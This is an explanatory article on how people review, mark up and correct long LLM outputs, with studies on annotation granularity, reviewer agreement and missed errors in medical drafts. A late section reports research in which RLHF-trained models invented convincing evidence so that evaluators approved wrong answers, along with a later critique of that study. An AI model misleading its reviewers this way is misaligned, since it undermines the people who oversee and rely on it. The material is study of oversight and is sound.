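# Human annotation and correction of long AI responses

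## How a long model response is reviewed and revised

In human annotation and correction of long AI responses, people read what a large language model has written and record what is wrong with it or what they want changed. A large language model is a program that generates text in answer to a request, called a prompt. The person giving feedback is called the reviewer, or the annotator when a developer collects the feedback as data. Reviewers may score a response, comment on it, edit its words, or mark a span, which is any continuous stretch from a word to several sentences. The model then uses the feedback to write a revision, or a developer stores the feedback and trains a later model on it.

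Annotating and correcting a long response is useful only if reviewers find the errors, the model follows their feedback, and the text or the later model improves as a result. Most of the evidence on these points comes from controlled studies from 2025 and 2026, many of which tested small models or used software in place of human reviewers.

### What makes a response long

The obvious measure of a long response is its length. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives average lengths, in tokens (words or pieces of words), for 100 reports from each of four "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write up what they find. Perplexity's reports averaged 1,245 tokens, OpenAI's and Qwen's averaged roughly 5,000 to 7,000, and Gemini's averaged more than 9,000, or about 7,000 English words.

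The number of things to check matters more to a reviewer than the number of words. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split generated text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. They pointed out that a long text often mixes facts that a reliable source supports with facts that it does not, so a single rating of "good" or "bad" fits the whole text poorly.

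The share of unsupported facts also rises slightly with length. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for biographies of 183 people at five requested lengths. An automated checker compared every fact with Wikipedia and, where that failed, with Google Search results. Sources supported about 94.5% of the facts at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. Because a longer text also contains more facts, the number of errors rises faster than the error rate. At 90.5%, a text with 60 facts has about six bad ones. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o, but a reviewer still has to check every claim because the bad facts look no different from the good ones.

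Checking is slow, too. In *DeepFact*, a study of how specialists verify deep research reports, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write that one report may contain hundreds of claims and that checking a single claim can take hours. They had their own experts check only 40 claims per report, sampled to favour the important and risky ones. A reviewer with a deadline has to make a similar selection, but without the sampling procedure.

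Long responses also strain a reviewer's memory. In *DxHF*, a study of an interface for comparing responses, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe how readers judging long text skip parts, forget what they have read, and fail to compare all the pieces in their heads. Someone who reads a number on the second page of a report may not recall it when a different number appears on the ninth. So for a reviewer, a response is long when it has many separate claims, uneven quality, and more text than one person can hold in mind. By this definition, a dense legal answer of 800 words can be longer than a short story of 2,000.

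### The review loop

Review proceeds in a loop. A person sends a prompt, the model returns a response, the reviewer reads it and records feedback, the model writes a revision, and the reviewer reads again. If the second reading turns up more faults, the reviewer records more feedback and the loop goes round once more. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, set this out in notation:

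$$y_0 = M(x)$$

$$f_i = F(x, y_i)$$

$$y_t = M(x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_{t-1}, f_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *M* is the model, and *y*₀ is the first response. The subscript *t* counts rounds of revision. *F* is the source of the feedback, and *f*ᵢ is the feedback on response *y*ᵢ. *F* is ordinarily a human reviewer, but in most of the experiments by Choi and colleagues it was a second model with access to the correct answer, because they wanted to run far more rounds than human experts could have reviewed. The first two revisions are *y*₁ = *M*(*x*, *y*₀, *f*₀) and *y*₂ = *M*(*x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, *y*₁, *f*₁).

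The model has only what is in the brackets to work with. If a reviewer had a standard in mind but did not write it down, the standard is not in *f*₀ and can affect *y*₁ only by luck. The input also grows with each revision because every earlier draft stays in it, errors included. For a 5,000-token report, the third revision starts from about 15,000 tokens of old drafts plus all the comments on them.

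*M* also returns a whole new text each time, so passages that nobody complained about can change. Choi and colleagues describe three ways a revision can go wrong: the model makes correct text wrong, repeats a mistake already pointed out in the feedback, or makes the requested correction but introduces new errors further on. At the second reading, the reviewer therefore has to check whether the model made the requested changes (uptake), whether it left correct passages alone (preservation), and whether it corrected other passages that depended on the error but were not mentioned in the feedback (propagation). On a long text, this can take nearly as much work as the first reading.

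### Two purposes of feedback

Feedback can be used to repair the response under review or to train future models. Repair changes only the response *y*, so the next person who sends the same prompt may well get the same fault. Training changes the model *M*, but usually weeks or months later, which is too late to help the reviewer who is waiting for a usable document.

Repair and training require different records. A repair comment can be as short as "wrong, see page 12" if the document it refers to is in the conversation. A training record has to be usable by people or programs that had no part in the review, and developers need thousands of these records in one format. A single review can still produce both. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark the faulty spans in each answer and to rewrite the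 answer to fix everything they had marked. They used the marks for training, and each rewrite is a repaired response.

Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that many applications now ask users to choose between two responses, and that whether these choices train later models or only measure how current ones compare depends on the application. A user's click in a chat application does not show which purpose it serves.

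### Training from preferences, and models as judges

Most of the human feedback that developers have used for this kind of training consists of preferences. The basic record is the preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with one marked as better. The format is popular because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. "Better" is only relative, as Lambert points out, so a pair can be useful even when both responses are wrong.

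*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such judgments to train its InstructGPT models, with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs per ranking. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives a response to a prompt a single score, which is higher when people are likely to prefer the response. Finally, the language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and the researchers used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error procedure, to adjust the language model towards higher scores.

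Contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But no person reads the responses in the last step of training, so whatever the contractors noticed while ranking affects the language model only through the single score the reward model gives each response.

Models have since taken over much of the judging. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses in place of a person, mostly to save money. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) gives the usual argument that human evaluation is good but expensive and hard to scale. In *Lecture 7* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. AI labels became the default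 because of this difference, though the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. LLM judges also have faults. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a judge that reliably repeats its verdicts may still favour a response for its position on the page. These faults matter for reading the research as well, since "the revision was better" in a paper can mean that a judge model gave it a higher score.

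### Early labelling screens

In the first interfaces for collecting preferences, workers judged whole responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), workers picked the best of four outputs. They disagreed considerably, even when they understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's interface, in which crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose the more helpful and honest of two possible replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from there.

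For each prompt, OpenAI's contractors rated every response on one page from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. On a second page they ranked all the responses, with ties allowed. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues capped responses at about 1,000 tokens, so even the average Perplexity report of 2025 would have been too long for the system. Consumer products often collect only a thumb up or down, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls a single bit. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that researchers have mostly treated such interfaces as an implementation detail, although their design affects the quality of the feedback.

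Wu and colleagues observe that a verdict of this kind does not show which part of the text has which type of error. Reviewers also differ in what they mean by "better". The experts in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) gave conflicting reasons for their choices between long answers, such as completeness and conciseness, and the paper concludes that an "overall" score is not meaningful. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators choosing between two responses reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

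In training, these idiosyncrasies partly cancel over tens of thousands of comparisons, and InstructGPT is good evidence that a usable signal remains. Repair can't rely on averaging because it uses one verdict on one response. If *f*₀ is only "4 out of 7", the model has to guess what to change.

### A briefing with four faults

In this invented example, a city's transport office asks a model for a 1,500-word briefing on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and supplies a report on a trial in another city. The model's draft recommends buying electric buses, but it has four faults.

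| Fault | In the draft | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | The fourth paragraph puts the saving in running costs at $20,000 per bus per year | The trial report gives $12,000 |
| Dependent conclusion | The last section says that the extra purchase price, $120,000 per bus, comes back in six years, inside the term of the city's eight-year loan | At $12,000 a year it takes ten years |
| Missing caveat | Nothing | The trial ran from May to September, cold weather shortens the range of the batteries, and the city has hard winters |
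| Slow opening | The first 200 words recount the history of the bus network | The recommendation comes too late for a busy reader |

A rating of 5 out of 7 would be fair both for this draft and for one whose only problem is the opening, which a colleague could fix in five minutes.

The wrong figure, $20,000, is easy to miss because it is plausible and the sentence is well formed. Only a reviewer who opens the trial report will catch it. After that, almost any kind of feedback is enough to correct it, because the error occupies one short span and has one right answer.

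The error in the conclusion is harder to catch because the arithmetic there is correct (120,000 divided by 20,000 is six). A reviewer who checks the last section on its own finds nothing wrong. To see the fault, the reviewer must have caught the wrong saving and remember, about a thousand words later, that the payback period is calculated from it. If the feedback names only the saving, the revision must also carry the correction through to the payback period. Otherwise it would give a saving of $12,000 in one place and a payback of six years in another. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues offers little reassurance here, because it used biographies, whose facts mostly don't depend on one another the way the payback period depends on the saving. They falsified the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, for instance by changing a birth date, had the model continue, and found the later sentences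 about as accurate as before (91.2% of facts supported, against 90.8%).

A reviewer can't mark the missing caveat in the briefing because there is no text to mark. In the study by Wu and colleagues, workers could apply the label "incomplete information" only to a whole answer, and they marked sentences in the source passages to show what was missing. To notice the omission in the briefing, a reviewer has to know something about how batteries perform in winter, or question the dates of the trial. The score that Min and colleagues devised is the percentage of facts in a text that a source supports, so it doesn't account for an absent caveat. With the figure and the payback period corrected, the briefing could score 100% and still mislead the city about how the batteries would perform in winter.

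Every sentence of the slow opening is true, and whether the slowness is a fault depends on the reader. A second reviewer might like the history. Shi and colleagues, whose screen breaks responses into lists of single claims, say that such lists do not suit judgments of tone, style or coherence. The remedy is also less definite than changing a number, because it involves cutting most of the 200 words, moving the recommendation up, and keeping whatever the rest of the briefing needs. Suppose the opening contains the only mention of the fleet's size, 80 buses, which the last section uses to work out the total cost. "Shorten this" is a reasonable instruction, but the model can follow it exactly and still delete the fleet's size.

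## Ratings, marked passages, comments and edits

A reviewer can record a fault in the briefing with a rating, a marked passage, a comment or an edit. Each gives the model different information for fixing it: that something is wrong, where it is, why it is wrong, or what should replace it.

### Six kinds of feedback

An overall rating, such as 5 out of 7, gives the model a measure of how satisfied the reviewer was, but not the reasons for any dissatisfaction. A comparison indicates only which of two responses is better. Reviewers can enter a rating or a choice in seconds, so most of their time goes to reading, and a comparison doubles the reading.

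Marking a span adds the location. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, define a span annotation as a set of four items:

$$a = \langle s, e, c, r \rangle$$

Here *s* and *e* are the start and end of the span, *c* is a category from a fixed list, and *r* is an optional reason. A bare marked span has only *s* and *e*, which give the model the location of the problem but not whether the reviewer objects to the fact, the wording or the relevance. Adding a category label *c*, such as "factual error" or "repetition", roughly indicates why the reviewer objects.

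A free comment explains what is wrong or wanted. It can refer to a span, a section or the whole response, so it can also point out something missing. An edit is a change the reviewer makes to the text. It gives the exact wording the reviewer wants, and comparing the two versions shows where the change was made, but not why. If a reviewer changes $20,000 to $12,000 in the briefing, the edit doesn't show that the new figure comes from the trial report.

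Marking adds little work once someone has read the text carefully. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two responses, and 455 seconds when they also marked spans and ticked reasons. Writing comments takes longer. For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) hired proofreaders to read GPT-4's summaries of whole books, highlight every confusing span and write a question about it. They spent about half an hour on each summary, which was at most 1,200 tokens long, and marked about six spans. Editing requires the most knowledge, because an annotator who doubts a figure can mark it without knowing the right one to replace it with.

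Applied to the four faults of the briefing, the six kinds of feedback work out as follows.

| Feedback | Wrong figure | Dependent conclusion | Missing caveat | Slow opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Lower score, no location | Lower score, no location | Lower score, if the reviewer notices | Lower score, if the reviewer minds |
| Comparison | Useful if the other draft has $12,000 | Useful if the other draft has ten years | Useful if the other draft mentions winter | Useful if the other draft opens with the recommendation |
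| Marked span | "$20,000"; the model must find the right figure | "Six years"; the cause lies elsewhere | No text to mark | First 200 words; the model must guess why |
| Span with label | "$20,000", factual error | "Six years", factual error; cause still unclear | Only a label for the whole text, "incomplete" | First 200 words, "too slow" |
| Free comment | "The trial report gives $12,000" | "Recalculate from $12,000 a year" | "The trial had no winter months; say what cold does to range" | "Start with the recommendation, keep the fleet size" |
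| Edit | Reviewer changes one number | Reviewer changes "six" to "ten" and rewrites the argument about the loan | Reviewer writes the caveat | Reviewer cuts and rearranges the opening |

Some annotation schemes have features for the harder columns. Chang and colleagues let annotators link two spans that contribute to the same problem. In the briefing, a reviewer could link "$20,000" to "six years" to show the model that the payback period depends on the saving.

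Omissions are harder to mark with spans, and Kasner and colleagues advise combining spans with other methods to cover omissions and overall style. In translation, annotators can compare the result with the original, and *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) provides a special tag for missing content. The proofreaders in *BooookScore* had no original, so they marked the places where they felt a gap. For example, they marked a sentence about "a mysterious man" and asked who the man was. Omissions of this kind were the most common fault they found. The briefing's missing caveat leaves no such gap, but a reviewer who already has winter in mind could mark the recommendation and ask "Does this hold in winter?"

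An annotator can mark the briefing's slow opening, though no single sentence in it is at fault. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, treat marks for such faults as approximate regions that show where a problem becomes noticeable. A model that receives a mark on the first 200 words needs to be told whether its boundaries are approximate or exact. If the model treats them as exact, it may rewrite every sentence inside the mark and leave the recommendation at the end of the briefing.

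### The size of the unit

Reviewers can judge a response as a whole or by paragraph, sentence, claim or word. This choice of unit is called granularity. Judging smaller units gives the model more precise feedback on which parts to improve, but requires more judgments.

For long summaries, researchers mostly used the largest unit. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. In only 44 of them did people evaluate the long summaries, and in 37 of those 44 they judged each summary as a whole. Krishna and colleagues tried a smaller unit. Their annotators decided for each clause whether the source document supported it, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses:

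$$F = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} F_c$$

*C* is the set of clauses, and *F*<sub>c</sub> is 1 if the annotator finds clause *c* supported and 0 if not. For summaries of science fiction stories, the standard deviation between annotators was 6.8 points out of 100 for clause-by-clause ratings and 18.5 for whole-summary ratings. For summaries of biomedical papers, it was 7.3 and 11.8, respectively.

Part of this gain is arithmetic, because an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single rating. Two reviewers who each reject two of 20 clauses both score the response at 90%, even if they reject different clauses. But the annotators also agreed fairly well on individual clauses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 in a further test where the researchers had planted errors in half of the clauses.

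Krishna and colleagues also found that judging a random half of the clauses produced much the same ranking of the summaries as judging all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). This saves work when the aim is to score a text, but it would leave half of the briefing's claims unchecked when the aim is to correct it.

*LongEval* covers only whether a source supports the text. *SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) studies coherence, meaning whether a summary holds together as a story. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

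| Unit | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary, rated from 1 to 5 | 0.19 | – |
| Segment of two to four sentences | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Sentence | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Words: a character appears without introduction | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Words: abrupt change of scene | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Words: reference to something not yet mentioned | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Words: inconsistency | 0.13 | 0.18 |

These figures make the smaller units look somewhat better than they are. The crowdworkers who marked spans had passed a qualifying task and received individual feedback, and the experts were the paper's authors. A segment also counted as faulty if it contained any mark, so two annotators could agree on the segment while objecting to different things in it. Still, 0.19 is very low, and it was unclear what the ratings measured. The workers were rating coherence, but their scores correlated slightly more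 closely with the number of grammar and other language errors than with the number of coherence errors.

Word-level agreement depends heavily on the type of fault. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar also found this in human-written related-work sections of academic papers. Four annotators marked the same ten documents. Their average word-level kappa was 0.83 for citation format errors, 0.40 for unsupported claims and 0.33 for poor coherence. But coherence had the highest score of any fault type, 0.69, on a measure of whether the marked spans overlapped. The annotators often noticed the same weak connection but disagreed about how far the problem extended. Ten documents is a small sample, but the distinction matters for repair because identifying the weak connection may be enough for a model to fix it.

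A comment also has to refer to a particular unit, such as a whole conversation or a single turn (one question with its answer). Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, followed two groups of annotators for about a year as they built conversations in which a model answers questions from retrieved documents. Seven annotators worked at IBM, as the researchers did, and could talk to them directly. Another 40 worked for an outside service and received all feedback through an intermediary. The IBM group reviewed the conversations, taking 30 to 45 minutes on each. They edited the model's answers and attached comments to the whole conversation or to a single turn.

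Rosenthal and colleagues report that experts' comments on single turns helped other annotators see which part needed fixing, and gave the outside group detailed feedback it could not get otherwise. They observed this in practice and did not run a controlled comparison of turn-level and general comments. The readers of the comments were also people, who can work out what a vague remark refers to when a model may not.

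### Error marking in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long worked with marked spans, and have measured their costs. Their most detailed common scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Trained experts mark each error, choose a category from a hierarchy (such as accuracy, then mistranslation) and grade the error as major or minor. A formula then turns the marks into a score:

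$$\text{score} = -5 \times \text{major errors} - 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

If the wrong figure, the false payback period and the missing caveat count as major errors and the slow opening as a minor one, the briefing scores −16. Kocmi and colleagues point out that longer texts get worse scores, because twice as much text of the same quality has twice as many errors.

Their own scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), leaves out MQM's error categories. Annotators mark spans as major or minor errors, then rate the passage from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. In a trial with English-to-German translations, the median time per paragraph was 29 seconds with ESA and 38 with MQM. The average of the annotators' individual medians was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. ESA also doesn't need trained MQM experts, who can cost twice as much as ordinary translators. Two groups of ESA annotators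 agreed better on scores than two groups of MQM annotators (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.28), although the MQM groups had used different software, which may explain some of the gap.

Agreement on the marks was poor. Kocmi and colleagues had the MQM annotators mark the same documents again two months later. Only 29% of the errors overlapped by even one character with the same person's earlier marks, and only 12% also had the same severity and category. Yet ESA and MQM each ordered about 95% of the pairs of translation systems the same way as an independent expert evaluation. Much of the variation in the marks cancels out over 2,000 passages.

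The final rating in ESA also reflects faults that annotators leave unmarked. When the researchers replaced part of a translation with random words, ESA annotators marked the damage only 56% of the time, but gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. A low rating with no marked faults is therefore a reason to ask the reviewer what they left unmarked.

### Noise or incomplete lists

Researchers disagree about what low agreement on spans means. Many of the marks may be mistakes or chance, or each reviewer may have marked only some of the faults. For example, if one reviewer marks only the wrong figure in the briefing and another marks only the slow opening, their agreement is zero even though both are right.

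Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure it. Ordinary kappa assumes a fixed set of items to label, but people who mark spans also decide how many spans there are and where each begins and ends. Suppose one reviewer marks "$20,000" and another marks the whole 20-word sentence around it. Both found the same fault, but the overlap covers all the words in the shorter mark and only a twentieth of those in the longer one. The usual score, F1 (the harmonic mean of the two shares), is therefore about 0.10 out of 1. To deal with this, *MisSpans* (2026), a study of false statements in fake news, counts exact and partial matches separately. Its annotators mostly agreed on the pieces of misinformation but not on their boundaries.

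But reviewers also mark different faults altogether. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators agreed moderately on preferences and negligibly on exact spans. The paper treats this variation as information. It argues that nobody had told the annotators to mark everything and that they might well have endorsed each other's marks if asked, though it does not report asking them.

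Kasner and colleagues, however, found that marks from crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying task were often wrong. They checked 108 marks on short texts such as weather forecasts, and judged 49 correct and 31 plainly incorrect. Another 17 had the wrong category, and the rest were partly correct or undecidable.

Asking reviewers to endorse or reject each other's marks would help to show whether the marks are mostly noise or the reviewers' lists are incomplete. Reviewers first mark the text independently. An organiser then pools the marks, without names, and sends them back for judgment. Reviewers will reject a large share of the marks if they are mostly noise, but accept most of their colleagues' marks if their own lists missed those faults. The organiser should also return each reviewer's own earlier marks, because people change their minds. Some false marks should be mixed in too, because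 people may approve whatever is already on the screen.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at Google. Professional translators received translations with errors already marked. They did not know who had made the marks, and could keep, change or delete each one and add new ones. The ranges below cover two language pairs.

| Origin of the mark | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted |
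|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% |
| A colleague | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% |
| Planted by the researchers | 13–25% | 4–5% | 71–82% |

The translators treated a colleague's marks much more like their own than like false ones. They added new marks equal to 55–59% of the colleague's total, and 30–41% when reviewing their own earlier work. Both results are consistent with the original lists being incomplete. However, the translators did defer somewhat to existing marks, and one kept 79% of the planted false marks. Agreement between separate groups of translators rose modestly after the second pass, from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39 on an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. Either the lists were still far from complete, or the translators were applying different standards.

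The best figure for text written by a language model comes from *BooookScore*. Chang and colleagues asked their four proofreaders to judge marks on summaries they had not annotated themselves. The marks came with the original questions, and the proofreaders endorsed 79.7% of the human marks.

Written reasons make such judgments easier, and sometimes lead people to withdraw their own. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label whether one sentence follows from another and explain each label, using 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explained labels, including their own, with names removed. They upheld 89% of their own explanations, and most of their peers upheld 83%. Agreement was 0.35 at the start, 0.50 after each annotator's withdrawals, and 0.69 when only labels with peer support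 remained. Some of that rise is automatic, since filtering removes unpopular labels. But in 188 of the 500 items the annotators took back a label entirely, so the original labels included real mistakes as well as legitimate differences.

Reviewers need another answer besides "endorse" and "reject" for matters of taste and interpretation. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had annotators sort their disagreements over what 47 Reddit comments implied. Depending on the question, all the annotators had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected slips and counted different but correct answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were over interpretation, and each side accepted the other's reading as reasonable. The annotators were sorting their own disagreements, so they may have been generous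 to each other. Reviewers would probably disagree in this way about the briefing's slow opening, and they would have to settle whose taste counts before the model can act.

Experts seem to disagree over marks mostly because each misses errors that others catch, though colleagues still reject roughly a fifth to a quarter of an expert's marks. The crowdworkers' marks contained much more noise. Majority voting is a poor way to combine reviews because it discards real errors that only one reviewer marked. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) suggests keeping every reported error and checking it later. Suppose three people review the briefing and only one opens the trial report. A majority vote would discard that reviewer's mark on "$20,000". A later check would keep it, especially if the reviewer's comment cites the page of the report that gives the figure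 as $12,000.

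## How often reviewers catch the errors

A reviewer must notice a fault before they can mark, comment on or edit it. Organisations that have a person review a model's output before it reaches readers often assume the reviewer will notice. To catch and fix a fault, the reviewer must read the whole draft, know enough to recognise the fault, not be swayed by confident prose, and then make the correction. Most measurements of how often reviewers catch errors come from medicine, where doctors already review large amounts of machine-written text.

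### Planted errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues tested all of these steps together in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, they gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

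- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, down to a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 fixed all four.

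PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, in a survey, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced mental workload. The drafts were also rated safe to use by 75%, empathetic by 75% and accurate by 70%. These ratings had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one reply with a serious fault, so a reviewer's satisfaction is weak evidence that a text is correct.

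The experiment was small, with four errors and 20 physicians, and no real patient was at risk. It also had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies, some of whom might have missed the blood clot even without seeing a draft.

### Reading the whole text

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in clinics, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors, meaning those that could plausibly affect a patient's care, from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes dictated by physicians at two American health organisations. The drop reflects two rounds of review, as professional transcriptionists first corrected the software's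 text and the physicians then reviewed and signed it.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | Errors of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the physicians removed about half of the remainder. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, who were left with only the errors the transcriptionists had missed. The transcriptionists also had better conditions, since correcting the text was their whole job and they had the recording to check it against.

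When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found these marks in 16 of the signed notes, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Spotting the marks takes no medical training, so the physicians had evidently either skipped the passage or seen the mark and signed anyway.

Even very careful readers miss errors. The study's two annotators counted errors using a transcript that the researchers had prepared by replaying the audio at different speeds. On a sample of 33 notes, each annotator still missed about 22% of the errors that the other found, though most of the missed errors were small changes to ordinary words.

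### Knowing what to look for

Reviewers do far better in some studies than Biro's physicians did. In a test by Gertz and colleagues, described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in a set of 200 radiology reports, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. The errors were omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of its responses. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the cardiologists who oversaw AMIE identified its hallucinations in most cases, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. Because the hallucinations were not planted, there was no complete list of errors to score the cardiologists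 against.

Knowledge explains only part of the difference between these results and Biro's. Experience made a difference of about nine percentage points in the radiology test. But the child in Biro's experiment had textbook signs of ketoacidosis, which primary care physicians know, and 15 of the 20 still let the reply through. Expectation may matter more, because Gertz's readers were asked to find errors, while Biro's physicians were using drafts to answer patients. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. The errors also differed, since a reader can notice from the text alone that a report has switched from the left kidney to the right.

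A reviewer who checks each number in the bus briefing against the trial report works much like a transcriptionist who has the recording, and knowing a lot about buses doesn't replace that checking.

### Confident and fluent drafts

People sometimes accept a machine's suggestion against the evidence in front of them, a tendency known as automation bias, and this does not depend on good prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5%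 among very experienced ones.

Reviewers may miss more errors when the text is fluent. O'Kane and colleagues argue that a polished note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

In a similar, older experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human preferences makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training procedure used for InstructGPT. They compared the output of small models, with seven billion parameters, before and after this training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors,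 had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
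| Programming, two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were barely more accurate than before, but their bad arguments improved. The original models sometimes defended one answer and ended up supporting the other, while the trained ones argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The evaluators put in no less effort, using the full three minutes on the questions in both cases and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

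The evaluators had only three minutes, though, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so they would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish one. They must have relied largely on the model's argument and whatever parts of the passage they had time to look up. Even before training, they approved more than 40% of the wrong answers.

Later work has undermined the study's claim about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the study's code cut the passages to 482 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86–88% of the examples without enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with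 full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of correctness. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. They still consider it plausible that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people, but the experiment no longer gives good evidence that ordinary preference training does so. The evaluators' judgments still support the narrower finding that, given the same time and pay, people accepted more wrong answers from the model whose arguments were more coherent. Even this finding doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the two models also differed in the evidence they invented and the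 answers they chose.

### Correcting what they notice

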